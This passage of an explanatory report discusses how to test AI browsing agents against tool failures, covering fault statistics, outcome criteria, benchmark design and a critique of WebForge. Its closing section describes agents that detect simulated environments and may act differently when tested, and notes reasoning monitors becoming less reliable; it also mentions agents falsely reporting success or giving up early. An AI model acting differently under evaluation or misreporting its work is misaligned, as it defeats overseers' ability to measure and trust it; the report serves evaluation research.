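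The missing failure rates also affect decisions about how to improve an agent. The notes and training that Chen and colleagues gave their smallest model raised its success by 22 points when 40 percent of calls were faulty and by 9 points when 5 percent were. Without faults, success did not improve, and the agent used about 19 percent more tokens with the notes and training. A company can't tell whether the extra tokens are worth paying for until it knows how often its own tools fail.

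Testers can publish each $s_c$ separately so that a company can put in its own shares. This works only if the affected tasks in the test resemble those in use, and they may not if, for example, CAPTCHAs appear mostly on purchases. Tasks with two problems also need their own group, because an outage followed by a user correction may do more harm than either alone.

Another option is to build the test from real use, so that common situations appear often without anyone estimating a rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut off each conversation after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts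 were no more accurate on average than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model, and the worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the test and production environments, and identified making tools realistic as a central difficulty. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. A representative sample of tasks is therefore not enough if the copied tools behave differently from the real ones. Browsing agents are harder to test realistically because a booking takes many steps and each can change the site, whereas the main study generated only one reply per conversation.

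### How small fault rates add up

If each tool call independently has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ calls is $1-0.99^n$. That is 26 percent for a task with 30 calls and 96 percent for one with 318, a plausible length for the long desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

If the agent recovers from a share $r$ of faults, the chance that it gets through the task without an unrecovered one is

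$$\bigl(1-0.01(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

If an agent recovers from 90 percent of faults, about 73 percent of its 318-call runs will have no unrecovered fault, compared with only about 20 percent if it recovers from half. For 30-call runs, the figures are 97 and 86 percent, so a short benchmark would make these two agents look much more alike than they would be on long tasks. These are not success rates, since an agent can fail for other reasons or finish despite a fault on an unimportant call.

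Real failures often come together, and this changes the result completely. Suppose the 318 calls are spread evenly over an hour and 1 percent of calls still fail on average, but some services fail in outages that begin at random times:

| Pattern of failures | Runs that meet a fault | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Single calls fail at random | 96% | Repeat the call |
| The service goes down for 30 seconds at a time | 71% | Wait, then repeat the call |
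| The service goes down for five hours at a time | 1.2% | Use another service, or stop and report |

If outages last five hours, almost 99 percent of runs encounter no fault. The rest usually encounter an outage that outlasts the task, and how well an agent recovers from single failed calls is a poor guide to how it will handle one.

A single outage can also affect several services or several test runs. If a hotel site and its obvious substitute use the same cloud provider, switching may not help. If a tester runs a whole benchmark during one outage, that outage can look like dozens of separate failures.

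### What to specify for each condition

A fault rate alone therefore doesn't define a test. Another team could repeat a test or judge its relevance only if the testers state:

- the type of fault, such as a timeout, a shortened list or a covered button
- its rate, and whether that means per call, per task or per hour
- its duration, preferably in seconds, because a slow agent may outlast a short fault just by thinking
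- its correlation, meaning which services and which runs fail together
- its visibility, from a clear error message to a wrong value that only another page would reveal
- its timing relative to irreversible actions, such as a payment
- whether a user is present, how quickly the user replies and what the user knows

The timing of a fault also limits which software a test can use, because a fault layer that blocks every call it returns an error for can't simulate a payment that went through before the error.

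Each condition also needs its own list of acceptable outcomes, because finishing the task isn't always possible or right. For the London booking, the list might look like this:

| Condition | Acceptable outcomes |
|---|---|
| A search times out once | The agent retries and makes the correct booking |
| The site stays down and no user is present | The agent stops and reports that it has booked nothing |
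| A list of rooms is cut short without an error | The agent finds the missing rooms, or warns that the list may be incomplete |
| The reply to a payment is lost | The customer has one reservation and one charge, or the agent stops paying and reports that the outcome is unknown |
| A CAPTCHA appears and the user is present | The agent hands over, then resumes from the right place |
| A CAPTCHA appears and no user is present | The agent stops and reports the block |
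| The site has ticked travel insurance in advance | The customer has the room and no insurance |
| The user cancels after the agent has booked | The agent stops, reports the reservation, and cancels it only if the user wants that |

Chen and colleagues gave no reward for stopping because an agent might learn to give up too soon. A tester can reduce that risk by giving credit only when no permitted route to finishing the task remains. If the test injects faults, the tester can use a log like the one Iannillo and colleagues' software keeps to confirm whether a site was really down.

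The test's own software needs checking too. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports that its simulated database had been returning wrong results without any error. For example, the database ignored misspelled field names, so a query meant to select some records returned all of them. The researchers had to invalidate six pilot runs and discard another 45. They found one of the faults only by deliberately looking for ways the test might be protecting the agent.

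### Fair comparisons between runs

A tester can measure a fault's effect by running the same agent on the same task with and without the fault. Iannillo and colleagues did this and added a control in which the layer that injects faults was active but changed nothing. Agents completed 95 to 100 percent of runs in this control and 93 to 100 percent with no layer, so the layer itself probably did no harm.

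Comparing two agents is harder because both should face the same faults. Using the same random seed, the number that starts a random sequence, doesn't guarantee this. In the software from Iannillo and colleagues, the faults depend on both the seed and the calls the agent has already made, so one extra search could move a fault from the payment to the confirmation page. A tester can avoid this by tying the fault to an event, such as the first attempt to pay.

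Recorded responses help in a similar way. If the hotel search always returns the same stored list, a price change can't favour one agent. But a recording covers only the requests made while recording it, so it has no reply for an agent that chooses other dates. It also can't keep track of a reservation the agent has just made. Recordings therefore suit searches better than bookings, for which the tester needs a working copy of the site.

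Even with identical faults, small benchmarks give imprecise scores. With 165 tasks, the size of InterruptBench, and a success rate of 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{165}}\approx 7.6\text{ points}.$$

Chen and colleagues estimate the noise in their smallest task sets, of 50 to 114 tasks, at about 5 to 7 points.

Running the same tasks with and without faults can make a test of this size more informative. Suppose an agent completes 83 of the 165 tasks without faults and 66 with faults, a loss of 10.3 points. If the two runs used different tasks, the margin of error on that loss would be about 10.7 points, so chance could explain it. If both runs used the same tasks, and the agent completed 25 tasks only in the run without faults and 8 only in the run with faults, the margin would be about 6.6 points, and the loss would be fairly clear.

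Repeating each task shows how consistent an agent is. An agent that always completes the same half of the tasks has a 50 percent success rate, and so does one that completes every task half the time. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish them by averaging $(2\hat{p}_t-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $\hat{p}_t$ is the success rate on task $t$. With enough runs, the first agent scores 1 on this measure and the second scores close to 0. The first is much easier to work with, because its user can learn which tasks to give it.

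For each agent, a tester should report at least five results:

- success without faults
- success under each fault
- false success, in which the agent reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't
- duplicate actions, including those that the agent later reverses
- cost, in time and money or tokens

Combining the results into one score would hide those that matter most to some users. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average can conceal a rare but severe harm. Measuring rare harms also requires large samples. If an agent makes no duplicate payment in 165 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.8 percent.

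Token use can also change the comparison. Under the default faults, the improved agent from Chen and colleagues used 117,000 tokens per run, while the original used 70,000, partly because it gave up early. But the improved agent succeeded about twice as often, so it needed roughly 267,000 tokens per completed task, compared with 324,000 for the original.

### Whether WebForge removes the trade-off

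Testers want realistic conditions, repeatable results, and enough tasks to detect small differences. These aims conflict because live sites change between runs and good copies take a lot of work. Yuan and colleagues estimate that TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated company, took about 3,000 person-hours for 175 tasks, or 17 hours per task. They call the conflict a trilemma and say that WebForge, their system for generating benchmark websites, resolves it.

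WebForge uses four AI agents in turn. One plans a task, one builds a website for it, one repairs the site and adds disturbances, and one checks in a browser that the task has a solution. In the example that Yuan and colleagues follow from start to finish, the user wants to book a wedding venue for 80 guests, on a date when the price is low and the white roses are in bloom. The finished site is a set of files that opens in a browser without a server.

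The claim about scale is the best supported. The system generated 1,260 tasks without human annotation and kept the 934 that its checking agent could solve. Running the tests still takes many tokens, though. On the hardest tasks, Gemini 3 Pro read about a million tokens per attempt. Testing it on 165 such tasks under eight conditions, five times each, would take 6,600 runs and nearly 7 billion tokens.

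The results are also mostly repeatable because the files don't change, but the disturbances are less so. On the wedding site, a pop-up appears after a new random delay of 5 to 15 seconds each time, so one agent may encounter it before typing anything and another while filling in a form. Even a fixed delay would favour some agents, because they work at different speeds. Showing the pop-up after a particular action would be fairer.

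The claim is weakest on realism. The wedding site's disturbances are a cookie banner and a pop-up that the agent can dismiss, and other sites may add simulated delays. Without a server, a site can't record a payment and then lose the reply. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sites can't faithfully reproduce live prices, several people editing at once, or database transactions that have to be undone.

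The repairs also removed some real obstacles. The repairing agent created pages for dead links and replaced the browser's own alert boxes with ordinary text, because such boxes can freeze an automated browser. This makes the tasks fairer, but real sites have dead links and alert boxes, and an agent that freezes on one still fails its user.

Keeping only solvable tasks has a similar effect, because it leaves out every task in which the right response is to stop. It also changed the mix of tasks, since 64 percent of the shopping and service tasks passed the check, compared with 89 percent of the information tasks. Only 13 of the final 934 tasks involve an irreversible action without an obvious warning. Gemini 3 Pro completed three of these, compared with 81 percent of low-risk tasks. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap suggests that benchmarks need many more of them.

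The wedding site also had an unplanned fault. When the checking agent entered the date, the form changed it to one in the year 0516, set the venue's price to $0 and showed a total of $7,920. The agent detected the problem and went back, but it had the solution, which gave the correct total of $11,440. An agent under test wouldn't have the solution. Unplanned faults like this can be realistic, but testers can only tell which failures they caused if they record them.

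The site gives a different confirmation code for each common mistake, such as the wrong number of guests, which helps testers see what went wrong. But the scoring checks only the agent's final answer, so it would pass an agent that made a wrong booking before the right one.

There is also little evidence that scores on WebForge predict success on real sites. Yuan and colleagues didn't formally compare results across benchmarks. They point out that another benchmark ranks Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an OpenAI model in the same order, but the OpenAI model was GPT-5 in one test and GPT-5.2 in the other. Two unrelated rankings of three models would also agree one time in six by chance. Running the same tasks with the banners and pop-ups switched off would at least show how much they affect scores.

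WebForge makes it easier to produce many repeatable sites with mild disturbances, but it doesn't remove the trade-off for server failures, blocked access or user interruptions. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding small simulated servers in future, and a layer that injects faults in front of those servers could cover some of the missing cases. The checking agent could then confirm which tasks remain solvable under each fault.

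### Copies, live sites and trials with users

No single design can estimate both $p_c$ and $s_c$ well, but three designs together might:

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copied sites with injected faults | Testers can repeat each condition and let agents make harmless payments | It includes only the conditions that testers thought of |
| Runs on live sites | Agents meet real blocks, advertisements and redesigns | Conditions change, and testers can't safely complete most purchases |
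| Monitored trials with users | Testers can count conditions in real tasks and see how users respond | Trials are slow and expensive, and nobody can repeat them exactly |

Copied sites are best for measuring success under a known condition, especially one that involves payment. Live runs are most useful for finding conditions the copies lack. They also show how often sites block the agent, but only for the tester's own network and browser. After repairing OSWorld, XLANG Lab recommended monitoring tasks continuously for changes and budgeting much more time for upkeep.

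Only trials with users can show how often each condition occurs in real tasks. A company could start with volunteers, set a spending limit and have staff approve each payment. If servers failed in 10 of 1,000 tasks, the estimated share would be 1 percent, with a margin of about 0.6 percentage points. That is precise enough for estimating the average success rate, but 10 cases would be too few to show much about how the agent handles failures, which would have to be tested on the copied sites.

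Simulated users cost less than real ones but may be a poor substitute. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a comparison of simulated users with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, on customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Agents' success varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users also asked more questions than real users and were more polite.

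A simulated user may also approve poor work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the user wants a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel, but the image tool fails. The simulated user gave similar approval to an agent that delivered image files and to one that delivered only prompts for making them. Testers can reasonably use a simulated user to send a correction at a fixed moment, but they shouldn't let it decide whether the agent succeeded.

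A trial can also check the whole estimate. Suppose the shares from one trial and the success rates from copied sites predict 80 percent success, but users in a second trial get only 65 percent. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, the testers have probably missed a condition or made their copies too easy. Williams and colleagues include a similar step in their method, repeating the same measurements after release to check their forecasts.

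### Whether artificial faults reveal the test

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently. It may retry a payment more freely if it decides that the payment is fake, or be more careful than usual if it thinks that someone is testing its caution. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which used simulated environments, most of the models tested considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated.

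Small details can reveal to agents that they are in a simulation. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents in early experiments noticed placeholder names, timestamps that counted up from zero and a clock that had stopped between two readings. After the researchers corrected these details, words such as "simulation" appeared in the agents' reports in only three of 672 runs, and none of those three agents claimed to be in a simulation. Recorded responses with old dates could easily reintroduce the problem.

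*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes an agent's suspicion that it is being tested when caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. A single timeout is unlikely to cause either, because real services time out too. A tool that fails on 40 percent of calls, or always at the moment of payment, might well seem artificial. Mixing faulty runs with many ordinary ones should reduce suspicion and would be closer to real use.

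Testers often check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this check may become less reliable. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Testers could compare how often agents mention being tested in runs with and without faults. A clear rise in the runs with faults would show that the faults were giving the test away, but no difference would be weaker evidence that they weren't, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.
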